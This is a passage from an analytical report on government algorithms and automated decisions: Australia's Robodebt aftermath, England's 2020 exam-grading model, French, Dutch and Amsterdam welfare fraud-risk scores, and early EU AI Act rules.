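After a change of government, Australia set up a royal commission in August 2022, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The report's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. Holmes also found the two departments' in-house lawyers "compromised", according to Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023).

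In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison.

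Holmes had concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed within a few weeks. The two conclusions are compatible, since a minister can neglect a duty to ask questions without acting corruptly.

The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during its investigation. The day after it reported, the Attorney-General told parliament that all the investigations arising from the inquiry had ended. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

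### Two settlements

The class action first settled for A$112 million in 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this was interest on money the government had taken from some of the 648,000 people in the group.

The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the group used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility, which would make the government liable for a much more serious wrong called misfeasance in public office. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. According to Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, this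 was the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Evidence of what officials knew had apparently made the claims worth much more.

Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without further proof. Those who had repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the claim caused them some loss. Others may seek an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers, for the first time, people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

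One claimant objected that victims again had to produce evidence, this time from a period when they had been least able to seek help or keep records. Another pointed out that the 2021 settlement had not required people to register, and that many of those affected might not realise they now had to. Beach thought the conditions were a fair way to share a limited fund. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), compared with the 433,000 who had faced unlawful claims.

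The same article puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it may be money the government had no right to claim.

Fixed payments from the new robodebt class action settlement are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual payments in mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). In September 2026 parliament passed a law to stop the compensation from counting as income and reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

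### A law still to be written

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Robodebt's averaging rule was so simple that anyone who had seen it could have found the flaw with a calculator. The commission also suggested a body to audit automated systems.

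Under other recommendations, departments would tell senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, and the tribunal would publish important first-tier decisions on social security. These changes would make it much harder for a department to lose hundreds of cases quietly. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024.

Progress on the wider framework has been slow. In 2023 the government agreed to consider one, as Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) shows it was still considering the idea in August 2025. In July 2026 it again listed a framework among its priorities, as Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

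On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks before automating a decision and to give affected people a meaningful explanation. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill has not become law.

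For now, some checks apply only when the government asks parliament to authorise a new system. Senate committees look at whether a bill would let software make decisions that call for judgement, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026). This scrutiny would not have caught Robodebt, because officials told Cabinet that the scheme needed no new law.

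Australia still has trouble with automated welfare decisions. Its system for penalising benefit recipients who miss appointments or other obligations had so many computer errors and unlawful decisions that officials began suspending some of the harshest penalties in 2024. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that the suspended penalties would resume, and said it was making the necessary computer changes and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*).

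## England's 2020 exam grades

Whereas the Australian government estimated people's fortnightly income from their own tax records, England in 2020 estimated pupils' exam grades partly from the results of earlier pupils at the same school. On 18 March the UK government announced that it was cancelling the summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which pupils take at 18 and universities use to select students, and GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to standardise grades across schools and keep the national spread of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual did this with a statistical model, which it abandoned four days after the A-level results came out.

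### From a ranking to a grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers gave each pupil the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked everyone taking the subject. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting grades. In earlier studies, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low.

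The 2020 predictions were generous too. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally imagined how their pupils would perform on a "good day". If Ofqual had awarded the predicted grades, the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year, and the share at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent.

For most classes, the model therefore used the teachers' ranking but ignored their grades. It started with the share of pupils at the school who had reached each grade in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted that share according to whether this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than their predecessors:

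P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who got a given grade or better. Both q and p are predictions of that share, q for this year's pupils and p for the past ones, based on how pupils across the country with similar GCSE results had done. The exam boards could trace GCSE results for only some pupils, and r is the share they could trace among past or present pupils, whichever is lower.

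At the school in Ofqual's example, 42.7 per cent of past pupils had got a B or better. The national pattern predicted 38.3 per cent for them and 43.7 per cent for this year's class, and r was 0.89. P is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent. The class had 35 pupils, so the top 17 in the ranking got a B or better. By the same method, the pupil ranked last got a U, the failing grade, largely because four of the school's 89 past pupils had failed.

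Finally, the exam boards gave each pupil an imputed mark based on their rank, then moved the national cut-off for each grade until the subject's overall results fitted a national prediction.

### Two top pupils and one top grade

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for A-level chemistry every year and one of them always gets an A*. This year two pupils would have got an A* in the exam, and their teacher ranks them first and second. If the class has similar GCSE results to earlier ones, the model awards only one A*, as in previous years, and the second pupil gets an A.

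Ofqual included the GCSE adjustment to allow for stronger classes, but one strong pupil barely affects it. In its example figures, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth for GCSE results went on to get an A*, compared with 9.2 per cent in the next tenth. If this year's class has one more pupil than usual in the top tenth and one fewer in the next, the expected number of A*s rises by 0.27, from 1 to 1.27, so the school still gets one A*.

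The second pupil could still get an A* if the exam boards lowered the national cut-off, which started at 600 marks. If the model allows the class five grades at A or above, the pupil's imputed mark is 587.5, so the cut-off would have to fall by at least 12.5 marks. Whether it did depended on results across the country, not on how much chemistry the pupil knew.

### Who gained from the small-class rule

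Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils taking the subject in 2020 and the number in the school's past data. This average is closer to the smaller number. If the size was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended teachers' grades with past results, and above 15 it gave the teachers' grades no weight. A school with four pupils in 2020 and 12 in the previous three years had a size of 6, so the teachers' grades carried 90 per cent of the weight. The chemistry class, with 20 pupils in 2020 and 60 in the past data, had a size of 30, so its teachers' grades carried no weight.

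Teachers' grades were generous, so subjects with small classes did well. About 72 per cent of schools and colleges offering Latin were below the lower threshold, and the share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In psychology, 8 per cent were below the threshold, and the share of grades at A or above was only 0.5 points higher than predicted. Ofqual had expected this. It could have kept the national totals down by grading larger classes more harshly, but it thought that would be unfair to those classes.

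The results also differed by type of school:

| A-level grades at A or above, per cent | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change from 2019, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 45.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 21.3 | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academies | 24.9 | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 37.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6 | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

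Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so the rule probably explains much of their gain, although these figures do not isolate its effect. Comprehensives started from a much lower share, so their 2-point rise was proportionally about as large as the private schools' 4.7-point rise, and the figures do not show a simple divide between private and state schools. Colleges, which often teach large classes, were the clearest losers and ended up below their 2018 level.

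### How often the model was right

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades submitted by teachers, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. It lowered about 25,000 by two or more grades.

Nobody can know how many of the final grades were wrong, but Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data, for which it had the real results. The model predicted the exact grade for 68 per cent of entries in history, 61 per cent in maths and 27 per cent in Italian. In maths alone, it predicted about 33,000 grades wrongly.

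Ofqual emphasised that most of the errors were small, though one grade is often enough to lose a university place. The model was within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. That count of subjects excludes schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, and including them lowers it to 41. Excluding them is partly reasonable, since many of those pupils would have received their teachers' grades in 2020.

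Ofqual also pointed out that ordinary marking is unreliable. It compared the model's accuracy with the chance that an examiner's marks lead to the grade a senior examiner would have given, and found a similar range. This is a good point, and few pupils would have known about it. But Ofqual's tests of the model assumed that every ranking was correct, whereas in 2020 the model relied on rankings that teachers had made without an exam, so its true accuracy was probably lower.

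The choice of model was also debatable. Ofqual tested 11 versions. One that relied less on past results where a school had few past pupils was slightly more accurate than the simpler version Ofqual chose, in all four A-level subjects compared. Ofqual rejected it because the simpler version did better in checks for bias against particular groups.

### What came too late

Ofqual consulted the public in the spring and received more than 12,500 responses. It told schools that a model would adjust their grades using past results and pupils' earlier attainment. But it did not publish the full method and the formal rules until 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The technical report was more than 300 pages long.

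According to *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the UK's exam regulators waited to publish their models because they had little time, did not want to make pupils anxious and worried that teachers would change their grades if they knew how the models worked. The OSR, which oversees official statistics, had itself supported the delay in a statement of August 2020.

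The worry about teachers no longer applied once schools had submitted their grades and rankings in early June. Ofqual had also spent April and May testing models on earlier results. It could have shown each school how the chosen model would have graded its 2019 pupils, much as the US Census Bureau's demonstration data did for counties. Teachers would quickly have found cases like that of the second chemist.

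Outside statisticians might have found them too. The Royal Statistical Society, Britain's main professional body for statisticians, had been raising concerns since Ofqual's first consultations, according to its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020). It thought Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few independent members and suggested adding two of its own Fellows. Ofqual said it could consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

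Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), writing for the Society, accepted that advisers should not give a running commentary on the group's work, but objected that the agreement would have stopped the two Fellows from commenting on the final model for years after the results. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* (2020) puts the period at five years. Ofqual's chair, Taylor (2020), disputed their account. Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* (2020) reports him saying that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group and left members free to discuss the model.

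The two readings may not differ much in practice, because a statistician who had seen confidential test results would find it hard to criticise the model without drawing on them. The Society said it had offered to help on more suitable terms but never received an official answer.

Pupils had little chance to correct a grade. Ofqual explained the appeal rules in July, in *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). Only a school could appeal, mainly over mistakes in the data or in how the exam board had applied the method. Pupils could not challenge their teachers' ranking. The second chemist had no grounds for appeal, because the school's data were correct and the exam board had followed the procedure. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then most university courses would have started.

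### Whether stable standards justified the grades

On 17 August, after protests, Ofqual withdrew the model's results and gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* (2020), Ofqual had to abandon the model because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used similar models, also went back to teachers' grades.

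When Ofqual's leaders appeared before the House of Commons Education Committee, its chair suggested that their written defence amounted to "Not me, guv". In his summary, they argued that they had done what ministers asked, that the algorithm was fair, and that the problem was people's refusal to accept grades without an exam.

Ofqual had good reason to keep standards stable. Universities compare applicants from different years and schools, and teachers in some schools had been more generous than in others. The model limited the rise in the share of grades at A or above to 2.4 percentage points, while using the teachers' grades would have raised it by 12.5. The reversal brought back the unfairness Ofqual had tried to remove, because a pupil with a strict teacher could lose out to an equally good pupil with a generous one.

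But stable standards cannot justify any particular pupil's grade, because they only show that the right number of pupils got each grade. If Ofqual had swapped the grades of the first and last pupils in every class, the national totals would have been the same.

The lack of an exam does not fully explain the anger, because most pupils accepted their teachers' grades, which did not involve an exam either. Those grades were higher, which no doubt helped, but they were also based on the pupil's own work. Under the model, good work could move pupils up the ranking but could not increase the number of top grades their class received. Exam boards also use statistics to set grade boundaries in a normal year, but they do it for the whole country, so two chemistry pupils in the same class could both have earned an A* in an exam.

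It was also unclear who should answer for the result, because Ofqual could blame its instructions from ministers, who could in turn blame the model. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) describes Ofqual as independent of ministers and accountable directly to parliament. But ministers can direct it to take account of government policy. They rarely use this power, though they did so several times during the pandemic.

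### A statistics regulator reviews a decision model

The Royal Statistical Society asked the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) to investigate. Days earlier, the OSR had said that its role did not include regulating the models public bodies use in their operations. It agreed to a review but excluded individual pupils' results and how best to award grades without exams, according to its *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020).

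The Office for Statistics Regulation published its review in March 2021. It judged all four UK countries' models by the principles of the code for official statistics: whether the organisations were trustworthy, whether the data and methods were good, and whether the models served the public. The review found that the teams had acted with integrity on a very difficult task. But they had placed great confidence in a model's ability to predict a single grade for each pupil while maintaining national standards, and had not fully explained how uncertain the results were. Agreement among statisticians about the method was also limited.

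The most useful finding was that the regulators had mostly checked totals and averages, and expected appeals to deal with problems with individual results. The OSR thought they should have looked in advance at cases where the model and the teacher strongly disagreed, because public concern about them was predictable. In England, they could sensibly have started with the 25,000 A-level results that fell by two or more grades.

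The OSR also thought much of the anger came from a belief that the models had disadvantaged poorer pupils, although the regulators' analyses showed that gaps between groups had not widened. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the model lowered teachers' grades by similar amounts for richer and poorer pupils overall. It lowered them more for richer pupils at A and A*, and more for poorer pupils at lower grades. These averages do not rule out unfairness to an exceptional pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades.

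The OSR made five recommendations, mostly to central government:

- The heads of the government's analysis and digital professions should provide joint leadership on models.
- Their departments should create a single directory of guidance.
- They should develop guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model.
- Whenever a public body uses a model, it should be clear what the minister who commissions it and the officials who build it are each responsible for.
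- Bodies developing advanced models of high public value should consult the National Statistician.

These are sensible steps, but none would give a pupil a new right to challenge a grade. The review's more general lessons do call for clear grounds and timing for appeals.

By the time the OSR reported, the government had ruled out using a model for the next set of grades. In January 2021 the education secretary said the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The OSR feared that other public bodies would also avoid models, even where they could be useful.

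The OSR followed up its review with *Guidance for Models* (2022), which also covers models used for decisions outside official statistics. The OSR's *A model's journey to Trustworthiness, Quality and Value* explains that the guidance includes lessons from the exam review and from a case study of QCOVID, a model that estimated people's risk from Covid-19. There is much less evidence that departments have used the guidance to change a decision system. The OSR does not regulate such systems, so it cannot make anyone follow the guidance. It has asked readers to send in examples of where the guidance helped.

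## Secret and open fraud-risk models in the Netherlands and France

Ofqual's model gave each pupil a grade, whereas a benefits agency uses a fraud-risk score to choose whose file to investigate. An investigator then decides whether the person owes anything. People rarely learn their score, so few can challenge it. The Dutch government kept the workings of its SyRI system secret until a court stopped the system. France's family benefits agency kept the code for its current score secret for years before publishing it online. Amsterdam designed a model publicly and then dropped it.

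### How a household gets a risk score

The French agency, Cnaf, pays family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households through local offices. Every month its software gives each household a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the chance that the household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months, whether it cheated or made a mistake.

Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the agency built the latest version. Staff checked a random sample of 12,000 files and found an overpayment of this kind in 18 per cent of them. Statisticians then looked for characteristics that were more common in those households, using a standard method called logistic regression. It gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a household and converts the sum into a score:

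score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the household has the characteristic and 0 if it does not, and each b is a weight. Having a characteristic multiplies the household's odds of an overpayment by e^b, which is called the characteristic's "odds ratio". A characteristic raises the score if its odds ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1.

*Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading a lawsuit against the score, lists many of the ratios. Suppose a household with none of the characteristics below has a 10 per cent chance of a large overpayment, or odds of 1 to 9. A couple might have one partner out of work (1.3), a child over 19 (2.1), €300 a month from a benefit for low-paid workers (2.6) and total benefits of between €200 and €1,400 a month (1.8). Multiplying the four ratios makes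 the couple's odds 12.8 times as high, which gives a score of 0.59. A household that earns twice the minimum wage and has none of these characteristics has a ratio of 0.4 and a score of 0.04.

Even if the score is accurate, about 41 of every 100 families like the first have no large overpayment. But the investigators' software lists files from the highest score down, and investigators check nearly all of the top 1 per cent, according to Cnaf committee minutes quoted in the brief. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many checks staff have time for.

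The score prompts fewer than 1 per cent of the agency's checks, as the agency stresses, but 92 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons with other agencies' records. The score led to 166,000 checks that year, including 46 per cent of all on-the-spot checks by investigators, often at people's homes. Investigators found fraud in 7 per cent of the cases selected by the score. A check can harm even people who have done nothing wrong, because it could lead the agency to suspend their payments as a precaution, according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

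### Whether people could game a published score

Agencies usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a score they understood. They do have fraud to catch. Cnaf, for example, detected €508.8 million of it in 2025.

The argument is strongest for inputs that people can easily change. If frequent visits to the agency's website raised the score, someone with something to hide could avoid the site. Cnaf's 2026 model leaves out website visits, phone calls and similar data for ethical reasons. Most of the remaining inputs are hard to manipulate. A family cannot change the age of a grown-up child, and it can lower its benefits only by giving up money. It could lie about its circumstances, but that could create the kind of error that investigators look for.

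One input is easier to exploit. Since March 2025 the agency has filled in claimants' income declarations with figures from employers and other benefit bodies, and claimants can correct them. The new score depends partly on how often and by how much they correct the figures downwards. A cheat who knows this could make fewer or smaller corrections. An honest claimant might also hesitate to correct a figure that is too high, and so lose benefit. Cnaf published the model despite these risks.

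The US Census Bureau once kept its rules for record swapping secret for a similar reason, because readers who knew them could have undermined the protection. But the Bureau's secrecy protected the people in the data, whereas keeping a fraud score secret preserves the agency's advantage over the people it scores. The Bureau later found a method that worked even when everybody understood it. Benefits agencies can also select people for checks at random, which nobody can game even if they know how it works.

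Judging by the French sample, random checks would find a large overpayment in about 18 per cent of files, so a score is only worth using if it does much better. La Quadrature du Net disputes that Cnaf's score is effective and argues that the agency has to prove that it is. In November 2025 Cnaf's own ethics committee heard that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, had been urging governments to abandon targeting models since 2017.

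### What the Dutch court could not check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") let Dutch authorities combine records that different public bodies held on the same people. The records could cover work, taxes, benefits, fines, debts, property, housing, education and health insurance. The software compared the combined records with a risk model and reported people who seemed worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud. A mismatch between records might have an innocent cause, such as a house move that only one agency had recorded.

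The authorities used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination by income and ethnic background, as Nazir explains in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*. A person in a richer area with the same irregularity in their records would not have been flagged. Civil society groups sued, with support from the UN's expert on extreme poverty, Philip Alston. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes his warning to the court that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights", particularly for the poorest.

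The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, because it thought people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The state described the model as fairly simple, but the judges could not check this.

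The law also did not require anyone to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. People could ask whether a register contained a report in their name, but someone who had never heard of a report had little reason to ask. A resident could therefore be investigated because of an outdated address and never find out why.

The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, and the government did not appeal. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the ruling a clear victory for residents of the targeted neighbourhoods, but it was narrower than that suggests. The judges found a risk of discrimination, but because the model was secret they could not establish whether it actually discriminated, which was its opponents' most serious accusation. Secrecy also made the system unlawful, so a government could respond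 to the judgment by publishing a similar model and telling people when it flagged them.

### How campaigners obtained the French code

France's score had been in use for more than a decade when La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked Cnaf for documents about it. The agency refused to release the code. In December 2022, the commission that advises on access to official documents found that Cnaf should release old versions of the code in full.

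In March 2023 the agency released most of the code for two of them, one used from 2010 to 2014 and the other from 2014 until about 2020. It withheld some variables that might still be part of the current model and refused to release the current model itself, according to Amnesty International's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024). This is consistent with the gaming argument, because nobody can game a model the agency has stopped using. But it meant campaigners could inspect only scores that no longer affected anyone.

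La Quadrature du Net published its analysis in November 2023. According to the politician Catherine Couturier's summary in a question to the government, the model's weights ranged from −0.81 to +0.89, so a single characteristic could multiply the odds by 2.4 or cut them by more than half. The model gave higher scores to the poorest claimants, especially when their situation got worse, and to single-parent families, as a memo by the trade union CGT Finances explains.

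Outsiders could see from the code which characteristics raised a score, but not whether they should have. Single parents might make more mistakes because the rules for them are more complicated. A high weight could then be accurate, but it could still be unfair to subject them to more home visits. To judge accuracy, outsiders needed to know how often the agency's checks of single parents found errors, and that information was not in the code.

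The analysis was still enough to start a lawsuit. On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, said in the organisation's *France* (2024) that the system treated disabled people, single parents and people in poverty "with suspicion".

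The plaintiffs were challenging a model they had never seen. Cnaf had developed it in 2018, testing 4,360 variables and choosing 41. The plaintiffs argued from the older code and the agency's public statements, and asked the court to treat discrimination as established unless Cnaf produced the current code. This would be a sensible rule when only one side has the evidence, because otherwise an agency could defeat a discrimination claim by withholding the model.

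### What changed when Cnaf published its new model

In January 2026 Cnaf replaced the 2018 model and, for the first time, published the source code of a score in current use. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists every variable. A household's score combines two models according to how many of the past 24 months each covers. One has 17 variables and covers the months before the agency began filling in income declarations, and the other has 11 and covers the months since. The 17-variable model will drop out in March 2027.

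Cnaf had made some good choices. It trained the model on randomly selected files, which avoids a common problem with fraud scores. An agency that learns only from people it already suspected will find most errors in the groups it checks most, and then check those groups even more. Cnaf also freezes the model for several years instead of updating it with the results of its own checks.

It excluded nationality, gender and address, and kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its connection with overpayments. Children's ages stayed in because some rules depend on them, but no rule depends on the claimant's gender. Disability benefits also passed this test, and are missing from the final model only because they did not improve its predictions.

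Removing a characteristic from a model does not stop the model from selecting people who have it. In October 2025 Cnaf's statisticians compared the households with the top 5 per cent of scores with all households on benefits. Under both the 2018 model and the new one, single parents, especially single mothers, were overrepresented in the top group. So were households in which the claimant or their partner came from outside the EU. The new model uses neither gender nor nationality, but other variables, such as income and the type of benefit, can partly stand in for them.

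The plaintiffs obtained this study because some of them sit on the ethics committee that Cnaf set up in 2025, and they gave it to the court. By their account, the agency then argued that its own study was not reliable or significant. That is hard to accept as a general objection, since the study covered every household on benefits in 2024 and so had no sampling error. One limitation is that the top 5 per cent includes many people whom nobody investigates, since checks prompted by the score reached only about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021. La Quadrature du Net replies that the imbalance is very unlikely to disappear among those with the highest scores. This is probably right, but a comparison of the households actually checked would show whether it does.

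Cnaf put the new code online on 15 January. According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf filed a brief five days later that still defended keeping the code secret and did not mention the release. On 28 January the group requested the code of the 2018 version, which had just gone out of use. People flagged by that version could read only the code of its replacement.

### The arguments before the Conseil d'État

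The first legal dispute is about whether the decision to check someone is fully automated. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Cnaf says that its investigators decide whom to check and can take other information into account. The plaintiffs answer that the score itself is the decision. They rely on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a credit score, even though a company's staff might still have made the final decision on a loan.

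Cnaf's committee minutes help the plaintiffs on this point. If investigators check nearly everyone in the top 1 per cent, they exercise little judgement about those households, even if they never see the score. The agency has a better case further down the list, where investigators have to leave many files unchecked.

The other dispute is about discrimination. Cnaf argues that it cannot calculate benefits without details such as family circumstances and income. The plaintiffs reply that using a detail to calculate a payment is different from using it to choose whom to investigate. The second use does need its own justification, but Cnaf can offer one. Means-tested benefits depend on changing incomes and therefore produce more errors, and a household that receives more can also be overpaid more. French law allows an agency to use sensitive criteria if it has a legitimate aim and its methods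 are necessary and appropriate, so the case depends largely on whether another method would work nearly as well.

Cnaf told the court that its targeting, "by construction", falls more heavily on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less on those with no income. Some of this follows from the agency's choice to predict overpayments, although a quarter of the money corrected by its checks is owed to claimants. The agency's reason is that about 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. This is a reasonable argument for recovering public money, but it doesn't show that recovery should matter more than helping people who have received too little. The agency also kept the €600 threshold from 2018 even though benefits have risen with inflation, so the model now targets overpayments that are smaller in real terms.

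Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). France's rights ombudsman had also submitted observations. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net called on the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which could set a rule for all member states. The written phase was due to end in January, and the coalition expected a public hearing in the spring.

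In their brief of 30 January, the plaintiffs also asked the court to consider whether the new version of the model had made the refusal to stop the scoring unlawful. This request applied only if the court found the original refusal lawful. French courts have allowed such requests since 2021, which keeps an agency from escaping review by replacing its software during a case. The published code gave the plaintiffs exact weights to challenge.

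Other French agencies are developing their own scores. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the national employment agency has used 7,000 files to test a model that chooses which jobseekers to check, and that the model could eventually cover more than six million people.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to address such objections before it used a model. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the effort in a joint investigation in June 2025. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed closer review before paying them. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

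The developers chose a type of model that shows how much each input contributes to a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Tests on past cases showed that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and the gap shrank.

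In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but in the other direction, and was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation and did not reduce the number of people investigated. The city ended the project that November.

Part of the reversal may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of one group of 200 people and 26 per cent of another group of the same size, the difference could easily be random. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about which group the model would harm in the long run. It is better evidence that the earlier correction could not be relied on, and the city needed a reliable correction before scoring every applicant.

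The city had also consulted its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project because the city was building a tool to look for wrongdoing among people who had come to it for help. Better bias tests could not resolve this objection to the tool's purpose. The US Census Bureau had left such value choices out of its consultation on privacy. Amsterdam did hear the objection, but it went ahead with the pilot.

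The end of Smart Check has two possible interpretations. In the first, the process worked, because the city set out what the model had to achieve, tested it and stopped when it failed. In the second, which is closer to the recipients' view, the city should never have started, and it stopped only because the model performed badly. The pilot's results don't show which is right, because a more accurate model would have met the city's aims without answering the recipients' objection. Dropping the model also did not end the suspicion that recipients disliked, because caseworkers went on choosing whom to investigate. Caseworkers' biases are harder to measure than those of a model with 15 known inputs.

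Openness let Amsterdam learn how its model's mistakes fell on different groups, which the Hague judges never learned about SyRI. In France, it let the plaintiffs cite the exact weight the model gave to a child over 19 instead of guessing how a hidden model worked. Neither kind of evidence can determine how many home visits to poor families are worth making to recover a given sum. A family with a score of 0.59 also still needs to be told that the score led to the visit, because they cannot learn this from the published code alone.

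## Which census safeguards work for government algorithms

When Utah narrowly missed a fourth House seat after the 2000 census, it knew how many people short it was and which method had caused the loss, and it could sue under a law written for such disputes. A French family that gets a home visit because of a score of 0.59 has none of these advantages. Several governments have now written rules for automated decisions that could provide some of them, but the rules differ in which systems they cover and who can enforce them.

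### The rules as they stand in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules. It classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including software that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. *Article 27*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a public body to assess the risks to people's rights before it first uses such a system. The assessment must cover which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, how staff will supervise it and how people can complain. *Article 26* also requires the public body to tell people that they are subject to the system.

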